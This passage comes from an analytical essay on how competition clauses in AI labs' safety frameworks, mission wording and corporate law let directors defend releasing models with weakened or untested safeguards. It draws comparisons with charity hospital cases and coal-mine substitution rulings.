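Uncertainty also favours going ahead, because the promises to delay apply only when there is clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its best judgement. Competition makes the information scarcer. Anthropic gave METR, an independent research group, access to internal data on how fast its AI was progressing, but withheld much of it from the public when METR published its findings in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder,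 as saying that disclosure risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That concern is reasonable, but if every developer acts on it, none will get the strong evidence about its rivals that would oblige it to wait.

The definition of the threshold involves judgement too, and Anthropic has since changed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the revised version. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what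 it expected from future models. Zinner also reports METR's calculation that the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, which is close enough to a doubling that Anthropic could defend either answer.

Under the February wording of Appendix A, a company about to develop a highly capable model must delay if it clearly leads the field or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, alongside the pause in releases that Eadicicco reported. But Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary and says it hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, Anthropic could presumably end the delay early without breaking a promise.

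### What Anthropic still promises unconditionally

Most of the unconditional promises are about explaining decisions. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must say whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. An outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted report that covers a highly capable model, and another outside body checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures.

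Anthropic also promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain or improve its existing safeguards against people with basic scientific training using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. For other safeguards described in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures. Anthropic can therefore drop one of these other safeguards, report this in the next document and still comply with its policy, although it says it should try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk.

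The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The Trust's approval is an important check because its trustees should have no financial interest in the company.

A report that relies on marginal risk must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe the company's efforts to get governments to act. It must also explain any benefits of going ahead, including "considerations related to our mission". Directors who wanted to defend a risky release as service to the mission would therefore have that defence in writing before anyone sued. But a critic could quote the report against them if it was thin or never explained why a short delay would damage the mission.

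### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind went further than OpenAI in the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI must confirm a rival's release, announce any adjustment and stay ahead of the rival on safety. Google DeepMind's statement set no such conditions, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that the company had departed from it improperly.

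Meta built the comparison with rivals into its risk thresholds. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios, and said Meta would stop developing such a model. But if a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model may not do so uniquely. Meta might then never reach the threshold, so it would not need a clause excusing it from stopping development.

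### How marginal risk can ratchet

All these provisions rely to some extent on marginal risk, which is a sensible way to measure the effects of one release. It becomes dangerous when every company uses it, because when one company loosens its safeguards, the added risk becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose three developers each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a month. A's filters let 10 through, B's let 20 through, and C, which has launched without comparable safeguards, lets 100 through. A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's, and both count an increase in overall risk as "meaningful" if it exceeds 10%. A and B take turns loosening their filters, perhaps because looser filters annoy fewer customers, but both always remain stricter than C.

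| Stage | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 100 | 130 |
| After one adjustment each | 22 | 34 | 100 | 156 |
| After two each | 37 | 51 | 100 | 188 |
| After three each | 55 | 71 | 100 | 226 |
| After four each | 77 | 95 | 100 | 272 |
| After A's fifth | 95 | 95 | 100 | 290 |

No single adjustment raises the total by as much as 10%. A's first adjustment, for example, raises it from 130 to 142, or about 9%. If A and B announce every step, they comply with all four conditions throughout, but the number of dangerous requests that succeed more than doubles.

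The requirement to stay more protective than C stops A and B just short of 100, but still lets them come close to C's level. If C's own policy contains only the 10% test, C can now go from 100 to 128, because the total has grown to 290 and the extra 28 is less than a tenth of that. A and B then have a lower standard to beat, and the process can start again.

The example assumes that not everyone A refuses will go to C. If they all did, and could get everything they wanted there, A's stricter filters would achieve little and loosening them would do little harm. That is the strongest argument for such a clause. But some people would give up, some would be caught while looking for another model, and some would find that C's model couldn't do what A's could. A company can estimate how many fall into each group, but it shouldn't assume that everyone switches.

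A fixed baseline would prevent most of the slide. If A and B had to compare the total with the original 130, they could add 13 successful requests between them, and A's first adjustment would use up 12. OpenAI's adjustment clause has no baseline date, although its framework uses fixed baselines elsewhere. For example, OpenAI judges whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 can't make that help look smaller.

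Honest companies can cause the same decline in safeguards by mistake, because each mainly sees its rivals' failures, which users post online. If company A underestimates company B's filters, it may make its own weaker than B's, and B can then cite A as a reason to loosen its filters too. Having one outside body test every company's models would reduce this problem, though the companies would have to let it publish the results.

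### The three-week case under an adjustment clause

The rule in the three-week case is stricter than OpenAI's real one, which promises outside testing of safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and high-quality testing is available. Suppose the company in the example has both the strict rule and a clause like OpenAI's on responding to rivals.

The board could use the clause properly. The rival's model is on sale, so staff could buy access and try the same 2,000 dangerous requests on both models. If the rival's model answered 240 of them and the company's own answered 40, the directors would have reasonable evidence that their filters were more protective. They would also have to assess the effect on overall risk, publish enough of the results to support their claim, and announce that they were releasing the model before the outside test. The release would then comply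 with the framework, though the same release would have breached it before the company adopted the clause. A critic who argued that the directors had betrayed the mission could not cite a broken rule, but could still attack the quality of the comparison, for instance if staff had used only attacks that the filters were trained to stop.

In the original example, nobody at the meeting knew whether the filters worked. Directors in that position can't honestly claim that their safeguards are better than the rival's or that overall risk won't rise. The clause might let them replace a three-week outside test with a few days of their own work, but it wouldn't let them skip both.

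If the board ignores the clause and votes to release, it is still in breach. The clause also makes the breach harder to excuse, because it shows that the company had foreseen a careless rival launching first and had decided in advance what it would do. A board that meets three of the conditions but keeps the adjustment secret is also in breach, and it deprives outsiders of the condition that is easiest to check.

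The most troublesome case is a company amending its framework the day before release. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version, with a record of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect. If a company with these rules followed every step, it could delete the testing requirement on Monday and release the model on Tuesday without breaking any rule then in force.

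Companies change these documents often, usually for defensible reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An amendment can also remove a whole subject. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

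The timing of an amendment may be the best clue to its purpose. When Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, it said the competitive situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it changed the rule before that situation could make the rule inconvenient. A board that amends its framework a day before a launch, with the outside test still three weeks from completion, has probably done so because the rule was about to apply. The amendment also leaves the filters as untested as they were on Monday, so it gives the directors no new reason to think the release serves the mission.

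Version 3.0 sets no waiting period between publishing a change and relying on it. If the company in the example had to wait a month, the outside test would finish first and the board would gain nothing by deleting the requirement.

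## How directors defend a framework breach as service to the mission

Even if no clause in the framework excuses a risky release, directors can defend it by appealing to the company's mission. The strength of this defence depends partly on the mission's wording, and OpenAI's wording gives its directors a lot of discretion.

### A mission that describes a result

Suppose a reckless company starts selling boat trips on a coast where two charities work, one founded to run a lifeboat and the other to ensure that nobody drowns. The directors of the lifeboat charity can't justify doing anything except running the lifeboat. The directors of the other charity could argue that they should sell boat trips themselves, with slightly better life jackets, because their customers would otherwise sail with the reckless company. This may be a terrible idea, but it isn't obviously outside the charity's purpose.

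OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, describes an outcome for the world. Rivals affect that outcome, so OpenAI's directors can treat what rivals do as a reason for acting. Anthropic's commitment to "responsible development" gives its directors less room to do this.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the email. Directors could cite the email as evidence that the founders had competition in mind all along, though a court would probably give more weight to the company's founding documents.

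A broad mission also helps critics. If directors may count the harm a rival would do, critics may count the harm of provoking that rival, and the benefit to humanity if the rival builds safe AI. OpenAI accepts this last point in its Charter, a 2018 statement of the principles that guide how it pursues its mission. It writes that it will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this outcome.

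Each side in a lawsuit could quote the Charter. Directors would cite its statement that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because advocating safety would not be enough. This supports the general claim that a careful developer must stay among the leaders, but it concerns capabilities rather than releases. If the board in the three-week case had waited for its test, the company would have had the same model in the meantime.

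A critic would quote OpenAI's promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that a race late in AGI development would leave no time for adequate precautions. Roughly the same thing happens when a board skips a test to match a rival's launch.

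OpenAI's promise to help safety-conscious rivals is a weak constraint. OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious, and it is not known to have ever applied the promise to a competitor. The promise is more useful as evidence of what the mission means. Because of it, OpenAI's directors can't claim that the mission requires their company to win, so they have to explain why a particular rival is not one they ought to be helping. That is harder if the rival has its own safety framework.

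Both sentences were still in the Charter in June 2026. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reported that the principles Altman published that April dropped the promise, but that OpenAI had left the Charter online. Under one of the new principles, adaptability, OpenAI reserves the right to change course, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*. Directors could cite this principle to argue that the old promise no longer describes how OpenAI pursues its mission.

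### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission to the tax authorities. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared its annual filings. The 2022 and 2023 filings gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 filing, which came out in November 2025, gives it only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained "safely", but her list shows the word only in the 2022 and 2023 filings. Older filings used the phrase "safe AI technology" instead.

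Gioino quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, as writing that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. His worry makes sense, because if the mission is to benefit humanity safely, directors have to show that a release was safe as well as beneficial. Without "safely", safety is one part of the benefit, and directors can argue that a large enough gain elsewhere made up for a loss of safety. OpenAI's answer is that its goal is the same despite the new wording. An AI that caused a catastrophe would certainly not benefit all of humanity.

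The change matters less in court than it may appear, because a tax filing is not a founding document, and the main clause of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation had not required safety before either. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues, 2025) quotes two versions of the certificate. The 2015 version gave the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and said the results would benefit the public. The 2020 version adopted the present mission and added that the corporation "may also" support efforts to develop the technology safely. Because "may" permits this support without requiring it, a claimant relying on this text would have to argue that the word "benefits" implies safety.

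### The argument in OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI has already made the competitive-necessity argument to a regulator. In April 2025 a group of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the company's planned restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May in a letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

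OpenAI starts with the Charter's sentence about the cutting edge but leaves out the promise to assist a rival. It then argues that staying at the cutting edge takes enormous sums. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, and OpenAI says donations could never have paid for that. Without more capital, it would have been "overtaken by far better funded for-profit enterprises" with no commitment to safe and beneficial AI, so it created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. By 2025, it says, the threat had grown. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. OpenAI argues that investors disliked its unusual structure, so changing it would bring in money and serve the charity.

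The claim about computing costs is well supported, and it is hard to see how a charity living on donations could have trained GPT-4. The claim about rivals is weaker. OpenAI correctly says that its competitors have no charitable mission, but it doesn't show that they are less careful. It mentions that xAI was a public benefit corporation as if this meant little, while proposing to turn its own business into one. OpenAI would reply that a nonprofit would control its version. The letter also doesn't name Anthropic, the competitor that would be hardest to describe as indifferent to safety.

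The evidence that OpenAI needed the change is mixed as well. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the structure. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that this seems to conflict with an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than one of those rounds could take. Both can be true, since a round can fill up even after many investors refuse, but in that case the refusals hardly threatened the company's survival.

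Blackwell and colleagues argued that OpenAI's need for money was largely its own doing, the result of rapid growth and a determination to be at the forefront. The company lost about $5 billion in 2024. That October, it accepted $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless it restructured within two years. A board that accepts such terms and then argues that it has to restructure is relying on a necessity it helped create.

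They mainly argued that OpenAI's assets were permanently dedicated to a charitable purpose and that its board had failed to protect them. They wanted Bonta to have the assets moved to independent charities. They cited the events of November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, partly over what they saw as his dishonesty about safety processes, and investors and staff forced his return. They also cited OpenAI's broken promise, made in July 2023, to give 20% of its computing resources over four years to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

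By the time OpenAI replied, it had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, so it could dismiss much of the petition as out of date. No judge heard either side's argument. The attorneys general of California and Delaware chose not to object to the revised plan in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still inherently contrary to the charitable mission.

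The letter defends a way of raising money, and only part of its reasoning applies to skipping a safeguard. It supports the general claim but does not address the specific claim that the company must skip a test to stay among the leaders. New capital can pay for more safety work, and a restructuring does not expose anyone to a cyberattack, whereas a model with untested filters might.

In one respect, the letter would hurt directors who had skipped a safeguard. OpenAI told Bonta that the world needs it at the frontier because its rivals have no commitment to safe AI. If its board then abandons a promised safeguard to keep up with those rivals, it weakens the distinction that made its lead valuable, and a critic could quote the letter in court to argue this.

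### Taking the three-week case to court

Suppose the company in the three-week case has OpenAI's structure, with a charity in control, and a state attorney general sues over the early release. The court would have to answer several questions, roughly in this order.

| Question | Who normally has to prove it | What the competitive-necessity argument contributes |
|---|---|---|
| May this claimant sue? | The claimant | Nothing |
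| Is the claim too late? | The directors | Very little |
| Did the board break its framework? | The claimant | It concedes the point |
| Did the breach damage the mission? | The claimant | A reason to think the breach helped |
| Should the court defer to the board? | The claimant, who must overcome a presumption | A rational motive for the decision |
| What would rivals have done? | Usually the claimant, as part of proving damage | A prediction that is hard to disprove |
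| What should the court order? | The claimant | A warning that the order would help the rival |

An attorney general would have little trouble establishing the right to sue. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Private critics would find it harder to establish this right. California can let a private person sue in the attorney general's name, as a "relator", but Bonta's office refused Musk's request for this status in 2025.

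Time limits also favour the attorney general. California generally gives her ten years to enforce a charitable trust, and the date of a release is public. A private claimant has less time and may lose some of it if the company announces that it is changing course because of competition, since a court may decide that critics should have known of their complaint from that day.

She would then have to prove that the board broke its rule. California's attorney general can demand documents and testimony under oath, so she could probably get the minutes, where the directors recorded that they had released the model without the outside test because of the rival. The competitive-necessity argument makes this part of her case easy, because directors who argue that a breach was necessary concede that it happened.

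Her first difficulty is connecting the breach to the mission. She has to show that humanity is worse off, or stands to be, because the company released the model three weeks early. The directors can answer that the mission concerns the state of the world, that the rival's model was already on sale, and that their own release drew some customers towards a safer product. She can reply that the company's own framework set out what it thought safety required. She could also cite any earlier statements the company had made about careful development, like those in OpenAI's letter. Both sides have serious arguments about what is good for humanity, but in most cases the judge doesn't have to decide who is right.

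### How far courts defer to directors

To overcome the business judgment rule in Delaware, a claimant must show that the directors had a personal interest in the decision, acted in bad faith, or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the classic example of gross negligence. Trans Union's directors approved the company's sale after a 20-minute oral presentation at a two-hour meeting, without properly studying the company's value. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had not made an informed decision.

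The same court extended this deference to charities in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation's shares. It declined to hold charity directors to the stricter standard for trustees, and said that courts can't second-guess the wisdom of their valid decisions, just as they can't with business directors. But it added that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets, and that any action that palpably threatens those goals is outside the charity's powers.

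If a release creates a serious danger of catastrophe, an attorney general could argue that it threatens the goal of benefiting humanity so plainly that the court owes the directors no deference. The directors would say that holding back threatened the same goal. If both courses carry some danger to the mission, a judge may well conclude that the directors were entitled to choose between them.

The competitive-necessity argument is strongest here because the directors don't have to prove that it is true. They could win even if they were completely wrong about their rivals, provided that they honestly believed the argument after informing themselves adequately, and that a sensible person could have acted on it.

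The board in the three-week case is vulnerable to the charge that it was poorly informed. Its members could say that they knew the filters were untested and took a considered risk, which courts protect. That defence is less convincing if they could easily have found out more before voting. They could have asked for a few days of internal tests, or for an estimate of how many customers they would lose in three weeks, but neither appears in the minutes.

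California's statute sounds stricter, but it still protects directors who make a mistake after proper inquiry. Section 5231 of the Corporations Code requires nonprofit directors to act in good faith, in what they believe to be the organisation's best interests, and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, including reasonable inquiry. In *Gaillard v. Natomas* (1989), which concerned an ordinary company's generous payments to departing executives, a California appeal court held that the business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who fail to inquire when the circumstances call for it. Under section 5231, however, directors who meet the standard are not personally liable even for acts that defeat the charitable purpose, so the section would protect a director who investigated the rival properly but reached the wrong conclusion.

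OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it is unclear which state's law would apply. Blackwell and colleagues accept that Delaware law governs its internal affairs, such as how the board meets, but argue that California law governs the charitable trust over its assets. OpenAI declined to argue the point in its letter. Delaware's standard for directors therefore probably applies, though a California court might still have some authority over the assets.

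The directors of a public benefit corporation have even more protection. Delaware treats them as having met their balancing duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Blackwell and colleagues complain that the statute doesn't treat owning the company's stock as a conflict of interest in itself. According to Obsolete, legal scholars in May 2025 could not find any case that had enforced a Delaware company's public benefit.

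As a condition of the 2025 restructuring, the directors of OpenAI's business accepted a stricter rule that they must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the rule, and Not For Private Gain (2026) ranks it as the most important of the 20 concessions. Directors therefore can't defend an early release by saying that it kept customers or pleased investors. But they can still say that the company needed those customers to remain influential, and needed the influence to make AI go well for humanity. The rule doesn't exclude this competitive-necessity argument, because the argument already treats profit as a means to the mission rather than an end.

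### Proving what rivals would have done

If the attorney general overcomes the presumption, the court may have to examine the claim about rivals, and the evidence is likely to be poor. The company's files are unlikely to contain a rival's plans. The attorney general could demand documents from the rival, which would fight to keep them secret. Even a full set would show only what the rival planned to do, and those plans could change.

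The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is this poor. In the earlier example with invented numbers, skipping the test was justified only if a three-week delay would have reduced the company's influence by more than 15%. Suppose the attorney general's economist puts the loss at 5%, the directors' economist puts it at 25%, and the judge finds them equally believable. Whichever side bears the burden of proof then loses, whether the attorney general has to prove that the release did more harm than good or the directors have to prove that it did more good than harm.

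The claimant doesn't always have to prove everything. When directors have a personal financial interest in a decision, Delaware courts generally make them prove that it was entirely fair. That test was designed for deals in which a director is on both sides, such as when a director sells a building to the company, and it fits a product launch badly.

In the three-week case, the attorney general would have one advantage. The rival had already released its model, so she wouldn't need to predict whether it would, and her experts could test both models and count how many dangerous requests each one answered. The remaining uncertainty would be about influence, where the directors' claim is hard to disprove but also hard to make precise.

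Even a successful claimant may struggle to get a useful remedy. The most valuable order would stop the release until the outside team had finished testing, so she would have to ask for it within days. Directors would then repeat the competitive-necessity argument, telling the judge that a delay would hurt the public by sending users to a less careful company. Once the results arrived after three weeks, there would be little left to order if the filters had passed, and attackers would already have had three weeks to exploit them if they had failed.

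Damages are no better as a remedy. Nobody can calculate what humanity lost. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware also let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A court could instead order the company to follow its own testing rule, appoint a monitor or, in an extreme case, remove directors. These orders would do more to control the next release than to remedy the one that led to the lawsuit.

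### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came closest to a real test of the mission defence, but jurors never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Musk sued in August 2024. He said that he had given $38 million for charitable purposes, and that the defendants had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a vast business on his donations. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

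OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit, and that it needed a commercial structure because advanced AI costs so much, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). William Savitt, who had co-signed the 2025 letter to Bonta, led the defence. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, and one pointed to the value it had generated for the nonprofit, CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. That value is a good answer to an accusation of looting, but it would not help much against an accusation of recklessness, because a charity's products can become more dangerous even as its assets grow.

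After three weeks of evidence, the case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so he had to show that it arose no earlier than August 2021. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he hadn't known of it, until a 2023 investment by Microsoft removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide the question before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

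On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they never went past the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Molo stressed afterwards that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust. Savitt called the decision "substantive" rather than technical. He is right that the jury rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when, but nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether competition could excuse it.

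Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, but it isn't clear that he has done so. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal in a different case, a trade secrets suit brought by xAI. An appeal over the charity would be difficult because appeal courts rarely disturb findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

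A win for Musk on the merits might not have helped a later claimant in a framework case much. Goldman says the court had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, and then whether Altman and Brockman had violated it. An attorney general suing over a skipped test would not need Musk's emails, because she could start from the charity's certificate. But she would have to prove that a safety decision damaged the mission, and Musk's case was mainly about ownership.

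### Two hospitals

Courts have ruled on similar defences from charities whose missions are easier to understand. The closest case to a necessity defence is *Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* (1999). The hospital was a specialist teaching institution in financial trouble. Its board decided to close it, sell its buildings to a cancer centre and a property developer for about $41 million, and use the proceeds to run clinics in poor neighbourhoods. The directors said this was the best way to continue serving the public in a market that had become unfavourable to small specialist hospitals.

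Before selling nearly all the charity's assets, the directors were required by New York law to satisfy a judge that the terms were fair and that the sale would promote the charity's purposes. Eliot Spitzer, the state's attorney general, opposed the sale, and Justice Bernard Fried refused permission on both grounds. He found that the board had set out to sell the property before seriously studying whether the hospital could be saved, and had then adopted a new mission to suit the sale. He also relied on the directors' "duty of obedience", which required them to carry out the charity's existing mission. Lenox Hill Hospital took over the institution the following year and kept it open, so closing it had not been necessary.

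The outcome depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. The board had hired advisers and had a plausible story about a difficult market, which might have been enough if Spitzer had had to prove that no reasonable board would have sold. Because the directors had to prove their case, every study they hadn't done counted against them. But the record was bad enough that they might have lost even under a more lenient rule.

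In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a Californian charity that had run a hospital in Los Angeles for decades leased it to a private operator and planned to spend much of the rent on clinics for the poor. Its directors argued that the clinics were a good use of the money and fell within the charity's purposes, which included broader charitable work among the sick. They didn't really plead necessity. The Court of Appeal wrote that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use" (quoted by Blackwell and colleagues), and held that the charity existed to run a hospital and couldn't give that up in favour of clinics.

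Those directors would have lost under any burden of proof, because the court had decided what the purpose was and they had plainly stopped serving it. If a mission is that specific, the competitive-necessity argument is irrelevant. A lifeboat charity, for example, can't justify selling its lifeboat by arguing that boat trips would save more lives.

Blackwell and colleagues used the case against OpenAI's decision to drop its commitment to open source, which meant publishing its technology for anyone to use. The 2015 certificate had included this commitment, though only "when applicable". The comparison is reasonable there because the commitment described an activity. It is much weaker against a skipped safety test, because OpenAI's present mission doesn't mention testing, or even releasing models. Its directors are more like those of a charity set up to improve health in Los Angeles, who could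 have replaced its hospital with clinics.

The Manhattan case is therefore the more useful comparison for the three-week board. If that board had needed a judge's permission before the release, it would have had no test results, no estimate of how much harm a delay would do, and no evidence that three weeks would reduce its influence, and the judge would very likely have refused. But a product launch needs no such permission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice to the attorney general of significant changes in corporate governance among the conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, and releasing a model early is not a change in governance. The attorney general would have to sue afterwards, and she would then have to prove her case despite the same gaps in the evidence.

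## How courts outside AI have treated "someone else would do it anyway"

In cases outside AI, defendants have often argued that someone else would have done the same harm. Coal mining cases are the closest comparison because they rest on a claim about a market, which a court can check.

### Coal that someone else would mine

The US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases on public land in Wyoming. The leases would keep two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal open for several more years. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to compare the environmental effects of a major project with those of doing nothing. The Bureau concluded that refusing the leases would not reduce the country's carbon dioxide emissions, because power stations would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere.

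Two environmental groups sued and won on appeal. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), Judge Mary Briscoe held that the Bureau's "perfect substitution assumption", that other mines would replace any coal it did not lease, was irrational and had no support in the record. The Bureau had given no figures for how much coal other mines could supply, how quickly, or at what price. It had also said that the replacement coal would cost more, and in a government forecast it relied on, a coal price 52% above the baseline in 2030 cut consumption by 16%.

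Wyoming argued in court that the replacement coal would come from the same cheap region, so prices wouldn't rise. Briscoe rejected this because the Bureau had never said so when it made its decision.

Partial substitution would not have justified the Bureau's conclusion. Burning the coal from the leases would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If other mines had replaced 90% of that coal with equally dirty coal, refusing the leases would still have prevented about 38 million tons of emissions a year.

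The environmental groups bore the burden of proof under a standard that strongly favours the agency, and they had given the Bureau no facts to contradict its theory. They still won because the Bureau had offered almost no analysis, which left, in Briscoe's words, "nothing for the court to defer to". Judge Bobby Baldock, who objected to his colleagues' remarks on climate science, agreed with them on this point because it depended only on basic economics. A court could similarly examine an AI company's claim about its customers without settling any scientific dispute about AI.

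The victory was limited. The court told the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts. The Bureau could also have lawfully approved the leases while admitting the harm, since NEPA lets an agency choose the more damaging option if it discloses rational reasons.

In New South Wales, a mining company also claimed that its rivals were less careful. Gloucester Resources wanted to dig an open-cut mine called Rocky Hill to produce 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. The state refused permission and the company appealed. Its economist argued that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand from steelmakers, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. The economist said emissions might even rise as a result, because Australian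 mines operated to some of the highest environmental standards in the world.

The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected the argument and upheld the refusal. Experts for both sides agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could supply the coal, so production was unlikely to move to dirtier mines abroad. The court also found it far from inevitable that India or Indonesia would approve a new mine, since they might follow Australia's example and refuse. The company had produced no price or supply evidence to show how much of its coal new foreign mines would replace.

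The finding about other Australian mines answers the claim about dirtier rivals, but if those mines could meet the demand, steelmakers would probably have burned about as much coal without Rocky Hill. The chief judge, Brian Preston, also reasoned that, whatever the market would do, an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because some hypothetical mine might cause it too. He quoted a 2018 ruling by a Dutch appeal court. The Netherlands had argued that it couldn't solve climate change alone, and the court replied that this argument would let every state excuse itself by pointing to the others, and that the claimants couldn't bring all those states before a Dutch court.

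### The Whitehaven mine

The fullest treatment of substitution is in an English case about a planned coal mine at Whitehaven, in Cumbria. West Cumbria Mining wanted to extract 60 million tonnes of coal for steelmaking by 2049. An expert for the objectors estimated that burning it would release about 220 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The company said global emissions would not rise, because British and European steelworks would buy its cheaper coal instead of American coal, and a roughly equal amount of American coal would stay in the ground.

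The minister granted permission in December 2022. By the time the case reached court, the government had conceded that the decision was unlawful, leaving the company to defend it alone, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission*.

In *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others* (2024), Mr Justice Holgate quashed the permission for the Whitehaven coal mine. He separated two questions that the company had treated as one. Mining the coal would inevitably lead to somebody burning it, so the mine was a cause of those emissions. Whether the mine would also keep American coal in the ground was a separate causal question. Any American coal left unburned might offset Whitehaven's emissions, but the mine would still be a cause of them.

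The company claimed the offset, so it had to supply the evidence. Holgate said the company needed to show that its coal would replace American coal almost tonne for tonne, and that nobody else would buy the American coal. On the objectors' figures, emissions would rise unless at least 99% of the Whitehaven coal replaced American coal. Even on the company's later figures, the threshold was 91.5%.

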